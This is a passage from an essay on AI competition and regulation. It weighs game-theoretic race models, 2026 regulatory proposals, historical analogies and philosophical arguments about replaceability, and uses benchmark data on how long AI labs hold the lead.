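| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises welfare |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

Only the middle band is a dilemma like the one in the payoff table, and it is the only band where Han and colleagues think regulation is necessary in a short race. In a long race, where the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, most teams behave safely without much pressure. In some of those cases, Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

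Opponents of AI regulation could reasonably cite this result, but it measures welfare as the average earnings of the teams in the race. In the main version, only the unsafe team suffers from its disaster, and in an extension, the other racers share the loss. Under these assumptions, a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable if it means finishing sooner. That may be sensible for a start-up that could go bankrupt, but not for a pandemic. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race by nine times the value of the prize, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3%, and rules would help in nearly all of the "innovation" band.

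The risk is also hard to know in advance, and a government that guesses wrong may punish useful work. To avoid this, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, suggest letting two teams promise each other before the race to act safely. A team that breaks its promise is punished by being slowed down, while a team that refuses to promise is free to take risks. In their simulations, this produced more safety in the middle band than punishment alone, without suppressing risk-taking where it was useful.

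In the main version, a safe team drops its precautions when facing anyone who refuses to sign, but Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety when safe teams kept their precautions regardless. A careful AI company would therefore not have to threaten to become careless. The arrangement still needs a penalty for breaking a promise. VandeHei and Allen found "no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, although the laboratories had signed the White House accord in the meantime.

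### What Amodei, Altman and Brockman proposed

The proposals of 30 November 2026 are based on this reasoning. Amodei outlined a five-part law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and auditing, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Public agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and could block their training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

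The remaining elements would slow companies down directly. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing further. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The wait is meant to leave time for testing and to keep AI from improving itself faster than people can follow.

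In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic illustrates the problem. It has voluntarily adopted an experimental wait of 14 days, Business Standard reports, while Amodei wants Congress to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone. A company in the payoff table would also accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too. The comparison proves little by itself, since Amodei calls the 14 days an initial measure and Anthropic may lengthen it.

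Amodei has a separate plan for company C. He writes that America can have "the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He also wants to stop China from using data centres remotely and to protect model weights from theft. He supports three bills that, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. In terms of the table above, he is trying to make x small enough that a domestic law is still worth having.

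A company can sincerely want a rule for everyone and still ask for a weak one. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October was milder than "power to block models" suggests. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Amodei wrote in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

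In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. Society could relax these limits as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman worry that more careful developers are at a disadvantage, and they complain that they increasingly have to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

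That complaint fits the easier game, in which companies race out of suspicion and would slow down if they could trust one another. If the laboratories are in the prisoner's dilemma instead, knowing what the others are doing will not be enough, because a standard without a penalty leaves the 4 in the payoff table unchanged. Diario TI points out that the essay gives governments no specific role and does not say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limits.

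The limits would also be hard to measure. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, together with other tests, and has decided to publish its own figures. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, telling rivals exactly how close the race is could also lead them to take fewer safety precautions, unless a binding rule stops them.

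### Governments in the same position

Countries can be stuck in the situation the table shows for companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a legal scholar at Peking University, calls the belief that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He says its supporters value each extra month of speed above any reduction in risk from oversight. This is the most extreme form of premise 5, and few politicians would state it so bluntly. Abiri argues that the belief depends on three false claims.

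One claim is that deregulation produces a lasting lead. Abiri answers that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads vanish in months, it makes little sense to give up safety permanently for them. But a rival that can catch up quickly can also overtake quickly, which makes a long delay by one side more dangerous.

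Abiri also denies that rules slow innovation much. He says that companies find good governance streamlines their work and that clear rules attract investment. Much of the research he draws on is about environmental regulation, where a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found generally small effects on competitiveness. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, and it certainly does not apply to a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days, which is meant to slow companies down. Supporters of such a wait have to admit the delay and argue that it is justified.

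Third, Abiri disputes the claim that deregulation makes a country more secure. This objection is stronger, because many of the dangers he lists do not depend on which country leads in AI. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation soon, help with biological weapons after that, and eventually systems that nobody can control. A test that stops an American model from helping a terrorist make a pathogen protects Americans even if China has no such test, though it protects them less if the terrorist can download a Chinese model with the same abilities.

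### When the rival is out of reach

Defenders of the original argument can accept this about A and B and say that they were worried about C all along. That is a legitimate position, but it means dropping the objection to rules on domestic rivals and showing that C is both careless and close enough to take the lead. Two historical cases give some idea of what happens when a rule does not cover everyone.

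When the British Parliament debated abolishing the Atlantic slave trade, opponents of abolition said foreigners would take over Britain's share. William Pitt, the prime minister, answered in 1792 that the evil would never end if every nation waited for all the others to agree. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and for decades the opponents' prediction looked largely correct. According to estimates in SlaveVoyages, a database historians compiled from voyage records, ships took about 2.0 million captives from Africa between 1776 and 1800, 1.9 million between 1801 and 1825, and 1.8 million between 1826 and 1850. Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders carried most of the captives after 1807.

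Britain then spent half a century extending the ban. It paid Portugal and Spain to sign treaties restricting the trade, and the Royal Navy stationed a squadron off West Africa that seized about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Brazil outlawed the import of slaves in 1831 but barely enforced the law until 1850, when British warships began attacking slave ships in Brazilian harbours. The number of captives fell to about 200,000 between 1851 and 1866. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole campaign, including lost trade, cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years.

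The opponents of abolition correctly predicted that others would take over the trade, but they wrongly treated this as permanent. Britain could hardly have demanded that other countries leave the trade while its own ships were still in it. But Britain had the world's strongest navy, and slave ships were easier to find than a training run in a data centre. Closing the main gap still took more than forty years, during which traders carried roughly three million people across the Atlantic. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot count on having that long.

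Rules for everyone can also fail because a signatory cheats, as happened with the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a weapons programme and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

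President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, and the United States does not seem to have suffered much for its restraint, probably because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Supporters of the argument can fairly say that AI may be different. If premise 3 is true and the leader's position largely determines the outcome, a rival that cheats successfully could do far more damage than the Soviet programme did.

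Inspections would therefore matter more for AI, and they are easier to arrange at home than abroad. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan might catch an American company that broke the rules, but they have no access to a Chinese laboratory. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline relies on each government to report its own accidents. When anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

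## Whether a worse replacement excuses taking part

Alibek was wrong about the Americans. But even if a weapons scientist is right that the work will go on without her, and that her replacement would be more ruthless, that alone doesn't settle whether she may take the job. Likewise, even if a worse rival would step in, an AI company has to explain why that makes it right to build something it considers dangerous. Philosophers have argued about this kind of excuse for fifty years, mostly with examples from weapons laboratories.

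### Glover's weapons scientist

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975; republished in Polish translation in the journal *Etyka* as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do it someone else will. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Consequentialists find the scientist's excuse hard to dismiss, because if the weapons get made either way, he seems to make nothing worse by taking the job.

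Glover did not think the argument could be answered by asking "What if everyone did that?" Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that the question has to describe the act fully. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But if the only scientists who did so were those whose refusal would hand the job to someone equally qualified, the result would be no worse than if they refused. Judging an act without considering what other people will do can be disastrous. A country in a military stand-off might disarm because it would be good if every country disarmed, and then be destroyed because no other country did.

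Glover preferred to look at the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do useful research instead, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research if he joins it. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite, and Glover thought that such acts of independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". The job may also change him. If he takes it planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and might find it hard to avoid deceiving people outside the laboratory too.

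Some side effects reinforce themselves. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Glover called such processes spirals and admitted that it is usually impossible to say where one begins. AI development may involve a spiral, since each new laboratory gives the others a reason to hurry and each respected researcher who joins makes it easier for the next to do so. If so, a company deciding whether to build can't assume that its rivals will act the same way whatever it does.

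Glover thought the excuse could sometimes hold despite side effects. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects has little influence and may have good reason to accept the job. But he noted that it could matter a great deal if someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell refused to go along. The head of a leading AI company is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist, so the side effects of joining in are much harder to ignore.

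### George and the appeal to integrity

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams described a similar chemist, George, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished his doctorate and is in poor health. His wife has to work, which strains the family and is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

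Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to overall well-being, would think it obvious that George should take the job. Williams doubted that taking it was right. He thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do, and he connected this with integrity. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of what a stranger would do.

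Williams thought side effects could not solve the problem. George might feel terrible about the job, but a utilitarian who thinks George was right to take it must regard those feelings as irrational and can't give them much weight. George also wouldn't set much of a precedent, because his decision is not very public and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. The point about precedent does not carry over to AI. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on competitors copying a leading company, so he can hardly claim that nobody will follow its example when it decides to build.

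Glover replied that people who refuse in order to keep their hands clean usually leave others to suffer for it. He illustrated this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel begins to pull her out with an onion, because she once gave one to a beggar. When other sinners grab her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover thought we could admire the character of someone who refuses on principle and still think the refusal was a mistake.

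MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, grants that Williams may be right about George, but points out that integrity gives people no reason to refuse a job if they have no deep commitment against it. George thinks chemical weapons research is wrong, whereas Amodei thinks advanced AI could bring enormous benefits, so he would not be betraying his convictions by building it. The appeal to integrity is much stronger for an engineer who believes nobody should build superintelligence and joins a laboratory only because others will build it anyway.

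### The conditions for a worse actor

Someone equally good would replace Glover's scientist, and someone more zealous would replace George. Wisor's *The moral problem of worse actors* (2014) focuses on cases where the replacement is much worse. In one, Captain Responsible receives an order to raid a village that poses no grave threat. A handful of people will die if he obeys, but if he refuses, Captain Reckless will lead the raid and hundreds will die.

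Wisor describes a case in which agent A is considering an act that would normally be wrong. If A doesn't do it, agent B, who is morally worse, will do it with much worse consequences. A can easily and reliably foresee both facts, and only one agent can perform the act at a time. Wisor argues that the act becomes more permissible for A as the difference in consequences grows, and that it can even become obligatory, but he doesn't say how large the difference must be. The act also remains objectionable, so A takes on additional duties by doing it.

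Foreseeability is the most flexible of these conditions, because we can rarely be certain whether another AI developer would fill the gap. Wisor would give the possibility of a worse replacement less weight as confidence in it falls, but not always zero. He imagines the United States cutting off aid to an abusive government when there is a 40% chance that a new backer will take over and let promising peace talks collapse. The possible loss is so great that even this chance deserves some weight. By the same reasoning, a modest chance of replacement by a reckless AI developer could matter, even though a high chance of replacement by a slightly less careful one might not.

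The consequences must also be much worse. A company would have to show that its additional precautions make a catastrophe substantially less likely, not just that it publishes longer safety reports than its competitors.

AI development fits the last condition badly. Wisor describes how Talisman, a Canadian company, sold its share of an oil consortium in Sudan under pressure from human rights campaigners. An Indian company that was less responsive to such pressure bought it. Only one company could own the share, so Talisman would have kept the other out by staying. But when Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they feared Google, Google went on building AI. OpenAI also went on after Amodei left to found Anthropic, so each new company added to the number of developers instead of replacing one.

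Wisor sets such cases aside. If each arms dealer who enters a war zone adds to the number of weapons there, a scrupulous dealer makes things worse by joining the trade. He also excludes a case in which hundreds of companies are ready to dump toxic waste in a river that a single load would spoil. AI would resemble the river if the danger came from the most careless developer near the frontier, because a careful company's presence would do nothing to stop that developer.

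A company might answer that its own contribution is too small to matter. Glover gives a counterexample. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They begin to have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's contribution as a hundredth of the total harm, not zero. Similarly, if ten AI companies each bring a dangerous system forward by a month, governments and researchers lose ten months of preparation, and each company is responsible for one of them.

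The company's best reply is that only one developer can be in front. If it leads, it occupies a place that a worse rival would otherwise have had. The safety argument for leading therefore fits Wisor's conditions better than the argument for merely taking part. But the lead is less exclusive than a share in an oilfield, because a rival a few months behind will soon build an equally powerful system.

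A careful company also takes some chips, customers and researchers that would otherwise have gone to its rivals. How much this helps depends on how much of the rivals' work the company displaces. If a dealer sells 100 rifles and other dealers would have sold 60 of them, the excuse applies to at most those 60, because the other 40 would not have been sold otherwise.

The excuse is stronger for individual employees than for companies. George's job is a single post, so by taking it he can keep out a more zealous chemist. A researcher who joins an AI laboratory may likewise keep somebody less careful out of a post. The company can't use this excuse, because it created the post.

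### Charity workers and defence lawyers

Replaceability can weaken the case for doing good as well as the case against doing harm. MacAskill imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less capable person would take it and save nine, so she saves only one extra life a week by taking it. MacAskill argues from this that Sophie might do more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away, since the person who would otherwise have the high-paying job would probably donate little.

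MacAskill applies the same reasoning to controversial jobs. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company. If somebody else would have done the work and emitted as much carbon dioxide, she harms nobody by taking the job, and her donations help people. He says that even the people most exposed to climate change would ask her to take the job if they understood the situation.

A trader who speculates on wheat, however, would make different trades from her replacement, and so might harm different people. MacAskill thinks her work can still be justified if the harm is an unintended side effect and either she causes less harm overall than her replacement would, or her donations do far more good than her trading does harm. An AI company is more like the trader than the engineer. An accident at Anthropic might harm people whom an accident at a rival would not have harmed, so the company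 can't claim that nobody is worse off because it exists.

MacAskill's historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than his replacement would have. George, too, would have pursued chemical weapons with less zeal than the other candidate. Both cases support taking the job and doing it slowly, whereas the argument about AI is that the careful company should lead. A company that leads may well take more precautions than its replacement would, but it also has to move at least as fast, which could make the race more dangerous for everyone.

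Talbot (2017), in *Replaceable Lawyers and Guilty Defendants*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from MacAskill about replaceability. He considers lawyers who expect that someone no less capable would take any case they turned down. He argues that it is wrong for them to defend people who should be punished, even if the defendant's right to a defence outweighs the rights that the defence might infringe. His reason is that if someone else will provide the defence anyway, the lawyer's reasons for providing it become extremely weak, but the reasons against weaken much less.

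If this is right, AI companies can't easily combine two of their favourite arguments, that powerful AI is coming regardless and that building it will bring great benefits. If it is coming regardless, most of the benefits are coming too, and a company that stayed out would deprive people only of whatever it would have added or brought forward. By Talbot's reasoning, the company's reasons against building something dangerous would still largely hold.

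The company can point out that its replacement would be worse, while Talbot's lawyers have equally capable replacements. This saves part of its case because, in Sophie's terms, the tenth life still counts, and so would any reduction in the risk of catastrophe. But the company should then argue only from that reduction, not from everything AI might achieve.

The deeper disagreement is about whether the reasons against an act also shrink. MacAskill thinks a reason based on harm disappears if the act leaves nobody worse off. Talbot's asymmetry requires a reason against the act that holds even if the act makes no difference. Williams's idea that we are specially responsible for our own acts would supply one, but people who find it unconvincing in George's case will probably find it unconvincing here too.

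### Does the excuse prove too much?

Glover recognised that the excuse looks worthless if it covers working as a hired killer, a gas chamber guard or a police torturer, jobs that somebody will always take. A consequentialist can answer that such jobs nearly always have bad side effects, and that most people who took them would have something better to do. Glover accepted that this makes the objection to being a torturer depend on circumstances. Where the side effects are too small to matter, he thought we should accept the excuse rather than look for absolute prohibitions. He added, half joking, that it might sometimes be better not to publicise this.

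Unlike Glover, MacAskill separates controversial careers, such as working for an arms company, from reprehensible ones, such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He doesn't defend the reprehensible ones, partly because he doubts that a decent person could bear to do them, and partly because he thinks there are much stronger moral reasons against them whatever their consequences. That is sensible, but it means that one has to decide how bad an act is in itself before using replaceability as an excuse.

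Wisor imagines a commander who can either lead a massacre of 1,000 innocent people or let his deputy lead it. If the deputy leads, the same 1,000 people will die and one more person will have a broken finger. Strict consequentialism implies that the commander should lead the massacre, which Wisor considers absurd. He thinks a difference in consequences can justify taking part only if it is large compared with the wrongness of the act. He makes an exception for the very worst acts, which the prospect of a worse replacement may make permissible but never obligatory.

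This matters for AI because a company can be safer than its rival and still be very dangerous. A calculation based only on the safety gap treats a company that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 11% to 1% the same as one that would cut it from 50% to 40%. But the second company would still impose a 40% risk on everyone, and on a view like Wisor's it would need a much better excuse. At most, it might be permitted to build, but it couldn't claim a duty to.

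### Building and lobbying

A good excuse for building AI does not by itself excuse a company for opposing a rule. The company builds because it can't stop its rivals. A binding rule might stop them, or at least make them take more care, so by lobbying against it the company would help to create the situation it uses as its excuse. In 2025, for example, OpenAI sought relief from state safety rules for companies that joined a voluntary federal programme, and its proposal did not limit that relief to careful companies.

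Wisor anticipated a version of this problem. He worried that arms-exporting countries might encourage other sellers to enter the market so that they could use them as an excuse. He doubted that the danger was severe, because people already excuse themselves by pointing to what others would do, and recognising the problem gives them no new incentive. He also expected the duties he attaches to the excuse to make such cases rarer and less harmful over time. People who use the excuse should say publicly that what they are doing is objectionable, compensate those they harm, and work for rules that make worse actors less common. An AI company that builds because of its rivals and then opposes a rule that would restrain them acts against the last of these duties.

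The invented figures from the earlier model show why the two acts need separate justifications. In that model, a rule covering both developers cut the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 12%. If the careful developer stayed out, the risk was 20% without the rule and 14% with it. Suppose the rule has a 40% chance of becoming law if the company says nothing, 30% if the company opposes it and 50% if the company supports it.

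| What the careful developer does | Chance that the rule passes | Expected risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out and says nothing | 40% | 17.6% |
| Builds and opposes the rule | 30% | 14.1% |
| Builds and says nothing | 40% | 13.8% |
| Builds and supports the rule | 50% | 13.5% |

The company can truthfully say that the world is safer with it than without it, even if it lobbies against the rule. But this doesn't justify the lobbying, because the risk would be lower still if the company built without lobbying.

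The company may answer that others would lobby anyway. Sometimes they would, and the bill would fail whatever the company did. Its lobbying would then do no harm, but the company could not defend it as a way of protecting its lead, because it would achieve nothing. If the outcome is uncertain, lobbying is more like the arms trade than like George's job, because many companies can lobby at once and each may make the bill a little less likely to pass.

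A company's lobbying is also harder to replace than it looks. A trade association could spend the same money, but it could not easily replace the testimony of a company known for worrying about catastrophe. Legislators may find such a company more persuasive when it says that a safety rule is unnecessary. A company's claim that its opposition makes no difference therefore becomes weaker as its reputation for care improves.

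The reply works better when the company takes a place that a worse lobbyist would otherwise fill. Suppose a bill needs industry support to pass, and its sponsor will let one company draft the amendments. If the careful company declines, a rival will draft them and remove all the penalties. The careful company might then be right to draft milder amendments, even if they weaken the bill. This case meets Wisor's conditions, including the condition that only one actor can act. The reply excuses an attempt to save as much of the bill as possible, and the company should say publicly that it would have preferred the stronger version.

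None of this applies in the same way to a rival that the rule cannot reach. An American company that opposes an American law is not keeping a Chinese laboratory unregulated, so it may have a case. But it still has to defend premises 4 and 5, and it can't establish either by pointing out that someone worse would build AI in its place.

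## Would another developer take the firm's place?

A company that says someone else would build AI in its place may be only partly right. Its rivals might make up all or only some of the progress lost by its absence, and that might take them a month or several years. The argument works only if they would make up most of it quickly.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and stops work. B immediately replaces A as the leader, but it still needs three months to reach the point where A stopped, so later advances arrive three months later than they would have. The delay will be longer if B had been learning from A, and shorter if B hires A's researchers and takes over its data centres.

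Premise 2 requires only that B take the lead. Premise 1, that the technology arrives at about the same time whatever the company does, also requires progress to continue at nearly the same pace. Evidence that rivals are close behind therefore supports premise 2 better than premise 1.

The argument also requires that rivals could match the company's capability but not its care. Yet safety methods can spread as other knowledge does. The more other companies adopt the techniques Anthropic publishes, as Amodei hopes they will, the less it matters which company leads.

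### How often the lead changes hands

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, held the top place between then and June 2026. Their median time there was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

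These figures count models, not companies. By a rough count from Epoch's data, the lead passed to a different company in about ten of the 17 changes. In the others, a company overtook its own model, as when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro 61 days after GPT-5. Epoch also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, and the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide.

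Several companies remained close to the top in the autumn. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Google model since February. In November, Anthropic took first place from Google on a different index, run by Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The leader can also vary by subject. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score when it came out but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

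Amodei said on 30 November 2026, in a remark quoted by The Business Times, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's scores support this. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 1.25 points a month. In late April 2026, Google's best model was three to six points behind OpenAI's, depending on the edition of the index. At that rate, the gap was roughly two to five months, and Google had closed most of it by October.

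So if one American company stopped, another would very probably lead. We can estimate how much progress would be lost by removing a company's models from Epoch's list and seeing how long the others took to match its scores. OpenAI is the obvious choice because it held first place for most of the period between August 2025 and June 2026.

| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First model from another company to match it | Time taken |
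|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.4) | 103 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (155.6) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (158.3) | 84 days |

Without OpenAI, the frontier would have reached these scores eight to fifteen weeks later, assuming the other companies had acted no differently. This estimate is rough, because a two-point error in a score could move a date by more than a month. Removing Anthropic's models instead changes almost nothing in this period, because OpenAI or Google led nearly all the time.

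The assumption that other developers would have behaved the same without OpenAI is doubtful. They would have had its customers, and probably many of its researchers and chips, which would have made them faster. But they would also have had less reason to hurry and nobody to learn from, which would have slowed them.

### What followers learn from the leader

Open-weight models raise the same difficulty. Epoch AI found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. For each day, Epoch identified the most recent leading model that was not clearly better than the best open model then available, and counted the days since it led. If the open model must score strictly higher than the former leader, the average lag is six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

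The stricter figure is probably closer to the truth. The average gap was 8 points, which would take a little over six months to close at 15 points a year. Epoch also gives two reasons why its method may understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months.

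Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make the highest-scoring open models on Epoch's list. They trail American companies by about half a year, but that lag reflects a period in which they have had American companies to follow. If American companies stopped, Chinese ones may take longer than half a year to reach today's American level, and may advance much more slowly after that.

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes several ways in which leading developers help others catch up. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked at scale, which had been the main uncertainty. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind.

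Followers can also copy a better model more directly by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This is a competitor's allegation, and we can't tell from it how much the copying helped. Knowledge also flows from China to America, as when Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

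AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, China would slow down too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect is unknown. The essay *America First* suggests measuring what share of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models, but describes its own argument as speculation. If the share were small, Chinese companies could replace American ones much more easily than the AI Futures Project expects.

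A developer that copies others' work still needs chips, however. Anthropic calls computing power "the most important ingredient" for frontier models and says democracies have far more of it. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads can last for decades when they depend on factories and practical know-how, as with stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Chinese company without enough chips might stay close behind an American leader by learning from it but struggle to advance the frontier itself. The rivals best able to replace an American company are therefore other American companies, which an American law can cover.

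### How a new competitor speeds up the rest

A company that starts developing AI adds its own research, but it can also make its rivals move faster. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. By 2021 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, but it was slow to release it to the public, partly because it feared that bad answers would hurt its reputation. OpenAI used the transformer to build ChatGPT, which it released on 30 November 2022.

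Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI so that Google would not develop advanced AI first, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led Google to speed up its own work. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April, Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

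Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that Anthropic had an opportunity to launch first, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but was unsure that it wanted to "kick off a race". He thinks the decision had real commercial costs. Supporters of the argument can point out that the race began anyway, though Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022, and a launch that summer might have started the race a few months sooner. The company's hesitation also made sense only if one company's launch can speed up the others.

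Companies founded by people who left older ones have a similar effect. After Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, Musk, who had left its board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Each founder brought experience from OpenAI and raised money from investors, some of whom might otherwise have invested it outside AI. OpenAI could replace the people it lost while the new companies grew.

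Amodei acknowledges that a leading company accelerates the field, and sees this as the tradeoff for its influence over other companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic could influence them while accelerating the field less. He argues that its racing induces others to race, and that by Amodei's own account it could still raise their standards from second place. A company in second place might have somewhat less influence, but it would put less pressure on the leader than a leader puts on everyone else.

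It is hard to say how much competition has sped up progress overall. Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The acceleration came only weeks after Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead, but Epoch points out that it also roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Competition may have encouraged companies to develop these methods sooner, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

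### Would the others have come anyway?

People who doubt that any one company made much difference can point to the forces that attracted all of them. DeepMind set out to build AGI in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Chips were getting cheaper, and researchers at several companies were noticing that models improved predictably with size and more training data. A team at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence of this in 2017, more than two years before a better-known paper from OpenAI. Once somebody had spent enough to show how much the method could achieve, investors would have wanted to fund more of it.

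This is a good reason to think that something like ChatGPT would have appeared without OpenAI, but not that it would have appeared in 2022. Baidu had the evidence but, unlike OpenAI, did not bet the company on it. People who think AI is dangerous would have considered even a delay of a year or two valuable.

The claim that another developer would take the firm's place is much stronger in 2026 than it was in 2015. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its data centres would still exist and its researchers would have offers from other laboratories within days. Alberto wrote in September that other companies would find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but a month later Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index. A founder who said in 2015 that AI was coming regardless was making a doubtful prediction, which has become safer partly because founders who believed it built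 companies.

### When leaving would be the better choice

In the earlier model, which used invented figures, the careful developer's exit raised the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 20%. Suppose exit also delays the frontier by three months, which is within the range that deleting OpenAI from Epoch's list suggests. Exit is then the better choice if each month of delay lowers the risk by more than about 1.7 percentage points (5 ÷ 3).

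| Delay caused by exit | Reduction in risk needed from each month |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 5 points |
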